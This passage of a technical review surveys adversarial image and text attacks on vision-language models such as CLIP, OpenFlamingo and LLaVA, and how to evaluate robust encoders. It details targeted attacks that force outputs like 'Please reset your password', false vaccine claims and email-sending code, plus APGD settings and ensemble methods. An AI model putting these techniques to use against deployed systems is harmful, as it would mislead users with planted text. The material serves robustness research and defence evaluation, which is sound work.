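The language model can answer some questions correctly under any attack on the encoder, because it does not need useful information from the image. Mei and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a zebra, which the model can answer as "black and white". This answer still counts as correct on the test, even though the attack has destroyed the visual information.

### Attacks that change the text as well

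The attacks above use text only in the loss, if at all, to guide the changes to the pixels. They leave the user's question and the class prompts unchanged. Another family of attacks changes both the image and the text that the model receives.

Co-Attack is an early example. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it perturbs both the image and the text given to CLIP-style models, and that its developers tested it on image-text retrieval and visual entailment. In retrieval, a model has to find the caption that belongs to an image, or the image that belongs to a caption, and the attack succeeds if the true match drops out of the top results. In visual entailment, the model has to decide whether an image supports a sentence.

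Ramesh Babu and colleagues extend the idea to question answering. They train a separate model to turn an image and a question into one joint vector close to the vector of the correct answer. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It perturbs the image with signed gradient steps within 8/255, much like PGD. It can't take such steps on words, so for the question it learns a probability distribution over replacement words, with penalties for unnatural sentences and for changing the original meaning.

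Because of those penalties, the resulting scores shouldn't be compared with the robust accuracies of an image attack. The pixel budget is a hard limit that anyone can check, whereas fluency and closeness of meaning are soft preferences scored by another model. If a reworded question has a different correct answer, a changed reply isn't an error. The reader also can't tell from a low score how much of the damage came from the image.

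Changing the text as well as the image may add very little to an attack on an undefended CLIP encoder. In the VEAttack paper, SGA and DRA, two successors of Co-Attack that alter both image and text, pushed the true caption out of first place for 100% of images on Flickr30k. VEAttack did so for 99.88% by changing only the image. The gap was wider when the altered inputs were tested on a different model, ALBEF, where SGA succeeded for 22.4% of images, DRA for 27.8% and VEAttack for 16.6%. VEAttack's rate rose to 35.4% when Mei and colleagues generated the images using FARE instead of plain CLIP.

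## Caption and answer losses against the whole model

A loss on the vision encoder's output can damage a caption only indirectly. An attacker with access to the whole model can instead compute the loss from the probability the model assigns to a particular text. This targets the text directly, but each step takes more computation.

### The sequence loss

The model's probability for a text $y$ is a product of token probabilities, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. With $x'$ for the altered image and $q$ for the user's text, the sequence loss is

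$$L_{\mathrm{seq}}(x', y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x',\, q)$$

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. An untargeted attack maximises this loss on a human-written caption or answer, while a targeted attack minimises it on a string the attacker chooses. Schlarmann and Hein use this loss to attack OpenFlamingo, and Malik and colleagues use it to attack LLaVA.

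The condition $y_{<l}$ means that each token's probability is computed from the correct preceding tokens. When the model generates a caption, each token follows whatever the model has already written. Attackers accept this mismatch because one pass through the model with the reference text as input gives all $L$ terms, each with a gradient. Picking a word during generation is a discrete choice, so no useful gradient passes through it.

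### A higher loss with an acceptable caption

Suppose the reference caption for a photograph is "A dog on a beach". Each word is one token, and the model always writes the most likely next word. The table shows the probability of each reference word, given the reference words before it, for the clean image and for two altered images, C and D, both within the budget.

| Image | A | dog | on | a | beach | Sequence loss | Caption the model writes |
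|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.46 | A dog on a beach |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 4.86 | A dog running on a beach |
| D | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.84 | A cat on a beach |

For image C, "running" is now the most likely word after "A dog". This more than triples the loss, but the caption is still a fair description. Image D has a much lower loss and a wrong caption. An attack that maximises the sequence loss will select C over D, and the evaluator will record a good caption for an image on which the model could have failed.

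The last three probabilities for image D are those of "on", "a" and "beach" after "A dog", but the model has written "A cat". Once the model's text departs from the reference, the remaining loss terms depend on the probabilities of words in a sentence the model is not writing. The attack may still be using part of the pixel budget to lower those probabilities.

A small rise in the loss can also be enough to produce an error. If the probability of "dog" drops from 0.80 to 0.48 and that of "cat" rises to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.51, but the caption now describes a cat.

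This affects targeted attacks much less. If the total loss on the target string is below 0.69, every token in it has a probability above 0.5 given the target tokens before it, and is therefore the most likely token at its position. A model that always picks the most likely token will then produce the whole target string, whereas no value of the untargeted loss guarantees a wrong caption.

### Which caption or answer to attack

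COCO has five human captions for each image, and the captioning score compares the model's output with all of them. The sequence loss needs a single text, so Schlarmann and Hein picked one caption for each image and raised the loss on that one. This can move the model from one good caption to another. If a second person had described the beach photograph as "A dog running along the shore", image C would have moved the model's caption closer to that description.

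Schlarmann and colleagues reduced this risk by attacking each of the five captions in turn. For question answering, where the datasets have ten human answers to each question, they attacked the five most frequent. They added targeted attacks meant to force the answer "Maybe" or "Word". These words are wrong for nearly every question, so a successful attack can't produce a synonym of the right answer.

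The results of Malik and colleagues suggest that the number of reference captions attacked matters, though they don't isolate its effect. For LLaVA with the FARE⁴ encoder at 8/255, the CIDEr score on COCO was 48.55 after an attack on one reference caption and 17.91 after a series of attacks on several. The series also attacked the more resistant images a second time at higher numerical precision, so the extra captions account for only part of the difference.

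In VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people about images, Schlarmann and Hein noticed that one of the ten answers to a question was often "unanswerable" while others were accurate. An attack that raises the loss on "unanswerable" makes the model less likely to decline and possibly more likely to give the real answer, which could improve its score. They therefore chose the attack's reference answer from the other answers, unless more than half of the ten were "unanswerable". The same problem can still occur in that case. If six people wrote "unanswerable" and four wrote "blue", an attack on the majority answer may push the model to "blue", which matches four of the answers.

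### Attacks on context images

OpenFlamingo can take several example images with captions before the image it must describe. Schlarmann and Hein call the examples context images and the last image the query image. They gave each kind its own perturbation budget, $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_q$. Setting $\varepsilon_c = 0$ restricts the attack to the query image, and setting $\varepsilon_c = \varepsilon_q$ lets the attacker alter all the images together.

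For untargeted attacks, the context images made little difference. With four of them, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on COCO was 94.56 on clean images. At 1/255 it fell to 11.30 when the attacker altered only the query image and to 11.09 when all five images were altered. On OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, accuracy was 1.86% in both cases. Altering the query image alone had already removed most of the model's performance, so altering the context images could add little. Clean context images gave little protection either, since the COCO score under attack was 9.59 without any.

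Targeted attacks worked much better when the attacker controlled the examples. The table gives the share of COCO images for which OpenFlamingo's output contained the exact target. The short target is again "Please reset your password", and the longer one is an eight-word sentence about side effects of vaccination.

| Target | Budget | No context images | Four context images, only the query altered | Four context images, all altered |
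|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
| Short | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Longer | 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| Longer | 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Altering five images gives the attacker five times as many colour values to change, which probably explains the jump from 53.20% to 86.00%. Whether such an attack is realistic depends on who supplies the examples. They usually come from whoever set up the system, so a third party who posts a doctored photograph online controls the query image at most. The two columns without altered context images are the ones that apply to that case.

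### Targeted success on undefended models

The longer target was much harder to force at 1/255, partly because every token has to be the most likely one at its position. If each token had an independent 95% chance of this, a five-token target would appear in full 77% of the time and a twelve-token target 54% of the time.

Length is not the whole explanation, however. In a short run against LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder at 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues forced a nine-word insult on all 25 images they tried. The eight-word vaccination sentence succeeded on 13 of 25, an instruction to visit a web address on 14, and a line of code for sending an email on 7. Web addresses and code contain many tokens that a language model would hardly ever write in a caption, so each of them needs a larger push. (The vaccination sentence also had its own set of images, hand-picked photographs of patients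 and syringes.)

The success rate doesn't count outputs that match only part of the target. Schlarmann and Hein also computed BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the target, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the longer target at 1/255 with no context images, BLEU-4 was 10.04 although the success rate was only 4.0%, so some of the failed attacks must have produced part of the sentence. An output that contains most of a false health claim counts as a failed attack but could still mislead a reader. All these OpenFlamingo figures come from 500 steps of APGD, and attacks with more steps succeed more often.

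Attacks can also force outputs from models other than OpenFlamingo and LLaVA. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tested LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL on 500 combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts. Depending on the model and the prompt, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded. These rates aren't directly comparable with those above, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge success, while Schlarmann and Hein checked for an exact match. Each rate also comes from the same ten images, so it may not generalize to others.

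### Robust encoders and what 0 of 25 permits

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the main targeted test of robust encoders on LLaVA-1.5. They chose six targets, including the insult, the email command, false health claims and financial advice, and attacked 25 images per target with 10,000 steps of APGD. The table shows the number of successful attacks out of 150.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
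|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 150 | 150 |
| TeCoA² | 0 | 5 |
| FARE² | 0 | 3 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| FARE⁴ | 0 | 0 |

The contrast with CLIP is far too large to be chance. But Schlarmann and colleagues also call TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ "completely robust" against these attacks, and 25 images per target are too few for that. Suppose the attack succeeds on a fraction $p$ of all images of the kind tested. The chance of seeing no success in 25 independent images is $(1-p)^{25}$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

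$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.113$$

At 95% one-sided confidence, the true success rate for any one target could be as high as about 11%.

Pooling the six targets gives 0 successes out of 150 and lowers the limit to about 2%. This figure applies only to an equal mix of these six targets, which the researchers chose by hand, whereas an attacker would choose whichever string works best. The attack's success seems to vary with the target. Against FARE² at 4/255, two of the three successes came from the financial advice, one from the web address, and none from the other four.

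The numbers are also not enough to show that FARE⁴ is better than FARE² in this test. If the two encoders were equally vulnerable, all three successful attacks would be against FARE² about one time in eight. For TeCoA, with five successes against none, the corresponding chance is about one in 32.

These limits account only for which images happened to be sampled, not for the chance that a better search would succeed. Even low success rates can matter in practice, because someone with the model's weights can try hundreds of images in private and post only those that work. A 2% success rate would slow him down but not stop him.

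Later tests at 8/255 gave conflicting results for FARE⁴. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which tests LLaVA with encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data, reports that 9 of 75 attacks on FARE⁴ (12%) succeeded across three targets. Malik and colleagues used the same design, with 25 images, three targets and 10,000 steps, but describe attacks on robust CLIP encoders such as FARE⁴ as largely successful at that budget. One possible reason is that they retrained FARE⁴ for images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of the original 224 by 224, which gives the attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change.

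### Blocked strings and wrong captions

A targeted attack counts as a failure whenever the exact string doesn't appear, whatever the model writes instead. In one example from Schlarmann and colleagues, the photograph shows a man in a red jacket skiing down a hill, and the attack tried to make LLaVA advise the user to sell his stocks. With FARE⁴, the model described a man standing in front of a computer screen, and with TeCoA⁴, it described a person in front of one. Both count as successful defences. The computer screen may come from the financial target, which would mean the attack moved the image's features part of the way towards its goal. In another example, the model with TeCoA⁴ described a black horse in the snow as a black dog.

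Untargeted attacks greatly reduced the same model's performance at 4/255, even though no targeted attack on FARE⁴ succeeded at that size. The untargeted attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO from 102.4 to 40.9 and its accuracy on VQAv2 from 68.3% to 30.5%. Causing any one of many wrong captions is easier than causing a particular one.

*Robust-LLaVA* reports both the success rate and the CIDEr score on the images from the targeted attack. For FARE⁴, the success rate was 0% at both 2/255 and 4/255, while the CIDEr score fell from 93.7 to 84.1. At 8/255, the success rate was 12% and the score was 53.9. The captions replaced with the target string can't account for all of that second drop. Even if those 12% of captions scored zero, the other 88% would have averaged about 61, well below the 84.1 at 4/255. The attack therefore degraded many captions that it failed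 to replace.

Targeted attacks are optimized to produce a chosen output rather than to lower the caption score, so a high score on targeted images isn't a worst case. The strongest encoder in *Robust-LLaVA* kept a CIDEr score of 109.58 on targeted images at a budget of 8/255, and none of the attacks succeeded. Under untargeted attacks at the same budget, on a larger sample of COCO images, its score was 47.12.

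## Steps, precision and ensembles in a strong attack

The loss determines what an attack searches for, but the number and size of the steps, the numerical precision and the number of attempts also affect how close the search comes to the worst allowed image. Changing these settings can change a robust score more than changing the defence does.

### How APGD sets its step size

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein tested a range of sizes on robust classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. With most sizes, the loss stopped rising after a few steps. With very small steps, it rose for longer but ended no higher. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress slows. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

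The first step has size $2\varepsilon$, the full width of a colour value's allowed range, so it takes the value to one edge of the range wherever it started. Schlarmann and Hein reduced the first step to $\varepsilon$ for OpenFlamingo because they found this made the attack stronger, and the later work on robust CLIP encoders kept the change.

Each later step combines a gradient step with part of the previous move, which is called momentum. With $\eta$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the return to the nearest allowed image, APGD computes

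$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)$$

Suppose a colour value has just moved from 99 to 101 on the 8-bit scale and the step size is 2/255. If the gradient is still positive, both plain PGD and APGD move the value to 103. If the gradient has turned negative, plain PGD moves it back to 99, but APGD moves it only to 100. Momentum therefore reduces the oscillation that large steps tend to cause.

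At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last checkpoint left it unchanged and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then. After halving, the search continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. The table shows them for a run of 100 steps at a budget of 4/255, with a first step of 4/255. The last column is for the case where APGD halves the step size at every checkpoint.

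| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Loss increases needed to avoid halving | Step size after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 2/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 1/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 0.5/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 0.25/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.13/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.06/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.03/255 |

The schedule scales with the length of the run, so a ten-step run reaches its first checkpoint at step 3 and a 5,000-step run reaches it at step 1,100. The first 100 steps of a long run therefore don't reliably show what a 100-step run would achieve. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss.

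Across 43 classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. APGD is therefore a better default than PGD, but evaluators still need to try other attacks.

### Step counts on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA

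Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo on 100 COCO images with a budget of 1/255 and measured the effect of the number of steps.

| APGD steps | CIDEr, untargeted attack | Success rate, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Ten steps are enough to ruin many captions but not to force even one target string. That makes sense, since almost any large change in the image features spoils a caption, whereas a targeted attack has to force every token of one string. OpenFlamingo would therefore have looked immune to targeted attacks if they had been tested with only ten steps.

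In the untargeted column, going from 100 to 500 steps lowered the score by less than four points, but going from 500 to 5,000 cut it by more than half. Someone who stopped at 500 steps could therefore have mistaken the small drop for convergence. Neither column has clearly levelled off by 5,000 steps, so the true worst-case score is probably lower still.

Schlarmann and Hein nevertheless used 500 steps for their main results, because more would have taken too much compute. On 1,000 COCO images at the same perturbation budget, 500 steps gave a score of 9.59, against 15.72 on the 100 images in the table. The size and choice of the image sample can thus matter as much as doubling the steps, so a comparison of step counts should use the same images.

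The result was similar for LLaVA-1.5 with the original CLIP encoder. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues made the model output the target string in 59.3% of 150 attempts with 500 steps, and in all of them with 10,000. With only 500 steps, an undefended model would have appeared to resist two attacks in five. At 4/255, 500 steps already succeeded every time. Fewer images produce the target within the smaller perturbation budget, so the search takes longer to find one.

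Robust encoders also leave fewer harmful images to find, so attacks on them may need even more steps than attacks on CLIP do at 2/255. The 10,000 steps that broke CLIP every time are a sensible minimum for a robust encoder, but they may not be enough. They also take a lot of computation. With six targets and 25 images each, testing one encoder at one budget for 10,000 steps takes 1.5 million forward and backward passes through the model.

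An attack used for training can be much shorter than one used for testing. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model on images from PGD attacks of one, three or five steps. The resulting COCO scores under a strong attack at 8/255 were 42.1, 43.5 and 42.7, respectively. A low step count in a paper's training recipe does not justify using the same count in the test, because a test attack is supposed to find the worst example, while a training attack only has to supply useful ones.

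### Half and single precision

Computers can store each number in 32 bits (single precision) or 16 bits (half precision). Half precision needs less memory and usually runs faster, which matters when every attack step runs a language model with seven billion weights. But it keeps only about three significant digits, and it rounds numbers smaller than about 0.00000003 to zero.

Rounding can weaken PGD and APGD because both use the sign of each gradient entry. If an entry rounds to zero, the gradient step leaves its colour value unchanged, and if a rounding error flips the sign, the value moves the wrong way. Both errors are most likely for small entries. Each of these contributes little to the loss, but an image has hundreds of thousands of them. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing gradients keeps some entries from rounding to zero without changing the direction of the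 attack.

Storing the image itself in half precision can also cause problems. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring half-precision numbers are about 0.0005 apart, or one eighth of 1/255. At a budget of 1/255, a bright colour value can therefore take only about eight positions on each side of its original value. After five halvings from a first step of 1/255, an APGD step is less than half that spacing, so adding it to a bright value changes nothing. The last part of the run, meant for fine adjustments, would then leave the bright parts of the image unchanged.

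It is uncertain how much this matters for VLMs. Schlarmann and colleagues describe the single-precision attack as stronger and more compute-intensive, but they don't report a test that varies only the precision.

### The 2024 ensemble attack

Schlarmann and colleagues built an ensemble attack that uses the cheap half-precision search first and saves single precision for images that resist it. For captions it works in this order:

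1. Run 100 steps of APGD at half precision against one of the image's five human captions.
2. Generate a caption for the altered image and compute its CIDEr score. Stop attacking the image if the score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k.
3. Repeat with the other human captions, one at a time, on the images that remain.
4. For each image still left, take the human caption and the perturbation that gave the lowest score. Continue from that perturbation with APGD at single precision.

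Suppose one image scores 8 after the second attack. It leaves the pool after 200 steps. Another image scores 80, 62, 45, 70 and 51 after the five attacks. The single-precision search then starts from the third perturbation, which gave the lowest score, and again tries to make the third caption less likely.

For question answering, the ensemble works through the human answers in the same way but drops an image only when the score reaches 0. It finishes with the targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and "Word" at single precision. On TextVQA it uses only "Maybe", because "Word" proved unnecessary.

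Schlarmann and colleagues compared the ensemble with Schlarmann and Hein's earlier attack, which runs APGD once, at single precision, against one human caption or answer. They tested both attacks on OpenFlamingo-9B, with either CLIP or FARE⁴ as its encoder, using 200 samples from each dataset.

| Encoder and budget | COCO, single attack | COCO, ensemble | VQAv2, single attack | VQAv2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
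| CLIP, 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| CLIP, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE⁴, 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| FARE⁴, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴ scores 74.1 on clean images from the full COCO test set. It keeps about three quarters of its captioning performance under the single attack at 4/255, but less than a third under the ensemble at the same budget.

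The two attacks give nearly the same result on plain CLIP, whose COCO score at 4/255 is below 3 under either one. They differ greatly only on the robust encoder. A researcher who tested the single attack only on the undefended model would have had no reason to doubt it, so success against an undefended model is weak evidence that an attack is strong enough to test a defence.

The ensemble was also faster, with an average runtime of 40 minutes compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes across both encoders, budgets and datasets. Most images probably leave the pool early when the encoder is CLIP and stay longer when it is FARE⁴, so the time saved on robust models alone is likely to be smaller than the average.

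The ensemble probably did better on COCO because it used additional human captions, repeated the search and used the CIDEr score to decide which perturbation to develop further. The sequence loss can be high for an image whose caption is still good, and checking the CIDEr score after each run catches some of these cases. Schlarmann and colleagues did not test the ensemble's parts separately, but higher precision can't explain the result because the single attack already used single precision. Targeted attacks can't explain it either, since the ensemble uses them only for question answering. Half precision and early stopping mostly explain the ensemble's speed.

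### What the thresholds leave unattacked

The ensemble stops attacking an image once it leaves the pool, so an image that leaves with a COCO score of 9 might have reached 0 under further attack. The reported scores are therefore too high, even compared with what the ensemble's own search could have found.

The error from dropping images inflates the CIDEr score by less than 10 points on COCO and less than 2 on Flickr30k, because the score for a dataset is the average of the scores for its images. For instance, if 60% of the COCO images were dropped with an average score of 4, further attacks on them could lower the overall score by at most 2.4 points.

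That is small compared with the 33.9-point gap between the ensemble and the single attack on FARE⁴ at 4/255, but it matters for very low scores. LLaVA with plain CLIP scored 4.0 on COCO at 2/255 and 3.1 at 4/255. Early stopping may account for most of both scores, so the difference between them is weak evidence of the budget's effect.

The thresholds are also a larger share of the clean score for some models than for others. Schlarmann and colleagues set them below 10% of LLaVA's original performance, and the 10-point threshold for COCO is about 9% of LLaVA's clean score of 115.5. For OpenFlamingo with CLIP, whose clean score is 79.7, it is about 13%.

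Question answering doesn't have this problem, because an image stays in the pool until its score reaches 0, the minimum. In both tasks, if the attack checks the model's output at half precision, the model may give a different answer to the same image at single precision. The final score should therefore come from running every altered image at the precision the model will be used at.

Early stopping also matters when researchers reuse the images against another model. The images that lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5 came from running this ensemble on OpenFlamingo. Many had probably received only one or two short attacks before they left the pool. Continuing the search might have produced images that lowered LLaVA's score further.

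### Single and ensemble attacks at 8/255

Malik and colleagues report two sets of scores at the same budget of 8/255, one of them marked with a star. The scores without a star come from one APGD run of 100 steps at half precision against one human caption or answer. The starred scores come from an ensemble modelled on the 2024 attack.

The table shows part of their results for LLaVA, on 500 images per dataset. Sim-CLIP⁴ is another version of CLIP fine-tuned to be robust while staying close to the original features. ViT-B/16 (AT) is an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web.

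| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, one run | COCO, ensemble | OK-VQA, one run | OK-VQA, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.30 | 6.34 | 1.63 | 8.12 | 0 |
| FARE⁴ | 108.69 | 48.55 | 17.91 | 22.92 | 8.08 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 106.80 | 38.06 | 14.96 | 22.96 | 12.80 |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 77.31 | 29.34 | 11.34 | 23.48 | 8.23 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 80.96 | 53.14 | 35.40 | 26.60 |

The stronger attack lowers some scores proportionally more than others. On COCO, FARE⁴'s score is 63% lower after the ensemble than after the single run, while AdvXLCLIP-L's is only 34% lower. As a result, AdvXLCLIP-L's score is 1.7 times that of FARE⁴ after the single run and 3.0 times after the ensemble. Testing with a weak attack can therefore make the gap between two defences look smaller than it is.

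A single attack run can also rank models incorrectly. On OK-VQA, FARE⁴, Sim-CLIP⁴ and ViT-B/16 (AT) are within 0.6 points of each other after the single run, with ViT-B/16 (AT) slightly ahead. After the ensemble, Sim-CLIP⁴ leads the other two by more than four points, though with 500 questions that lead is still uncertain.

Small improvements are especially easy to miss with a single attack run. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model adversarially, starting from AdvXLCLIP-L. Average question-answering accuracy at 8/255 rose from 32.5% to 34.0% when they tested with the single run, and from 25.9% to 30.2% with the ensemble. The 1.5-point gain under the single run might not seem to justify adversarial training, but the gain under the ensemble is nearly three times as large.

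Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking the attack as well as the budget. LLaVA with FARE⁴ at 8/255 on COCO scores either 48.55 or 17.91, depending on the attack. Neither score is comparable with the 2024 results for FARE⁴, because Malik and colleagues retrained the encoder for larger images and retrained the rest of LLaVA to work with it.

### No attack is strongest on every model

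*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares three attacks on ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. These models match images with texts using a network that processes both together, and the task is retrieval instead of captioning. The proposed defence reduces the model's attention to function words such as "the" and "of".

Tian and colleagues tested it with PGD, AutoAttack (which they label "APGD") and "masked APGD", which hides the function words from the model while the attack builds the perturbation. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's ensemble for classifiers, which combines two versions of APGD with two other attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the undefended models. The targeted results are for finding an image from a text in Flickr30k, and the untargeted results average that task and its reverse.

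| Model, type of attack and budget | PGD | APGD | Masked APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, targeted, 2/255 | 3.38 | 14.68 | **65.88** |
| ALBEF, targeted, 4/255 | 8.72 | 16.09 | **80.92** |
| TCL, targeted, 2/255 | 10.29 | **70.55** | 66.66 |
| TCL, targeted, 4/255 | 37.66 | 81.11 | **81.63** |
| BLIP, targeted, 2/255 | 25.10 | **63.26** | 50.19 |
| BLIP, targeted, 4/255 | 61.18 | **86.39** | 71.27 |
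| ALBEF, untargeted, 4/255 | **94.71** | 83.81 | 81.75 |
| BLIP, untargeted, 4/255 | **99.80** | 94.01 | 89.82 |

Masked APGD is by far the strongest targeted attack on ALBEF, even though Tian and colleagues designed it to get around a defence that this version of ALBEF doesn't have. On BLIP, ordinary APGD does better than masked APGD. Plain PGD is the strongest untargeted attack on both models, which is surprising because AutoAttack usually beats PGD on classifiers. This may reflect how the attacks were set up for retrieval. A researcher who used only APGD would have estimated that 16% of targeted attacks on ALBEF succeed at 4/255, when at least 81% can.

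How researchers combine several attacks also affects the measured success rate. Tian and colleagues average the success rates, or the relative changes in them, over the three attacks. An attacker could instead try all three on each image and keep whichever works. The combined success rate would be at least as high as that of the strongest attack, and higher if another attack succeeds on an image where the strongest one fails.

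Averaging over attacks and taking the strongest one can lead to opposite conclusions about a defence, as results for TCL show. Tian and colleagues report that their defence reduces the success rate of attacks on TCL at 4/255 by an average of 13.55% in relative terms. When the task is to find an image from a text, PGD's success rate falls from 37.66% to 30.36% and APGD's from 81.11% to 58.64%. But masked APGD's rises from 81.63% to 86.24%, so an attacker who picks the best attack succeeds slightly more often against the defended model than against the original.

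### Convergence checks

Several tests that need little compute can show that an attack has missed the worst allowed image, though no test can prove that it has found it. A few dozen images are often enough, as long as the tests use the defended model and the perturbation budget in question.

The simplest check is to run the attack for longer. With APGD this requires a new run, because the step-size schedule depends on the planned length. Doubling the steps is a weak check, because OpenFlamingo's score changed little between 100 and 500 steps but fell much further afterwards. A tenfold increase is more informative. If the score drops noticeably, the original number of steps was too low, and the evaluator should report the lower score.

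Restarting from new random points can help when the search settles in a poor region and further steps don't get it out. APGD's return to its best image is not a restart in this sense, since it keeps the search in the same region. It helps to record how many new images each restart breaks. If the fifth restart still breaks several, a sixth probably would too. Repeated runs raise separate problems against a defence that adds random noise, because the model's output can change even when the image stays the same.

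A plot of the loss against the number of steps can help explain a failed attack. If the best loss is still rising at the end, the run was too short. If it never rises, the gradients may be zero or the precision too low. If the loss rises but the captions stay good, that suggests the objective is wrong. A curve that rises early and then flattens is ambiguous. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with momentum levelled off at every fixed step size, yet APGD found higher losses on the same models. They plotted the loss for APGD runs of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps, which is more informative than one long curve.

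Trying other losses guards against a poorly chosen one, which more steps can't fix. For captions and answers, this means attacking other human references and adding targeted attacks, as the 2024 ensemble does, and perhaps trying a loss on the vision encoder. Malik and colleagues tested their best model with APGD and two attacks based on the CW loss, and found similar results at 8/255. This is reassuring, but they compared averages of clean and attacked performance, which halves any difference between attacks because clean performance is the same for each.

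Comparing budgets requires no new runs if the results already exist. A score that rises with the budget shows that the search failed, as it did for PA-Attack on POPE. In Malik and colleagues' single-run results for LLaVA with CLIP, accuracy on TextVQA was 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255. The increase is tiny, but on the same questions it means that the search at 8/255 missed harmful images, and the ensemble did reduce accuracy to 0. An evaluator can avoid such reversals by starting the search at the larger budget from the best image found at the smaller one.

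The last check uses a budget so large that no defence could work. At 128/255, every colour value can reach the middle of the scale, so the attacker can turn any photograph into the same grey rectangle. If the model still seems to describe the photographs well, the attacker's search must be failing.

The score should then fall to its floor, which the evaluator has to work out for each task. For captions, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human COCO captions among the images and got an average CIDEr score of 3.01, so a working attack should bring the score near or below that value. For questions, the floor is lower than the accuracy on a grey image, because an attacker can push the model towards wrong answers even when it could guess the right ones from the question alone. On VQAv2, LLaVA with the undefended CLIP encoder had a clean accuracy of 75.46%. The single run at 8/255 reduced this to 26.34%,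 while the ensemble reduced it to 0. An attack that leaves an undefended model with over a third of its clean accuracy is too weak to test a defended one.

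## What budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 allow

Even a perfect search can only find harmful images that the budget allows, so a robust score also depends on $\varepsilon$. Papers on VLMs mostly use budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A model that resists attacks well at 1/255 can fail almost completely at 4/255. A mistake in the code can make the real budget much smaller than the reported one.

### From fractions to pixels

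An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of $k/255$ lets each value move up to $k$ steps in either direction, which gives $2k+1$ possibilities, including no change. There are fewer near the ends of the scale. For example, a value of 0 cannot go lower, so it has two possibilities at 1/255 and five at 4/255.

The total size of the change also depends on how many values the image has. The usual measure is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is largest when all $d$ values move by the full budget:

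$$\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{d} = \frac{1}{255}\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3} \approx 1.52$$

| Budget | Options per colour value | Possible colours per pixel | Largest ℓ2 change, 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3 | 27 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 5 | 125 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 9 | 729 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 17 | 4,913 | 12.17 |

Turning one black pixel white is an ℓ2 change of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The largest perturbation at 1/255 has a smaller ℓ2 norm than that, and the largest at 4/255 has about the same norm as turning 12 black pixels white.

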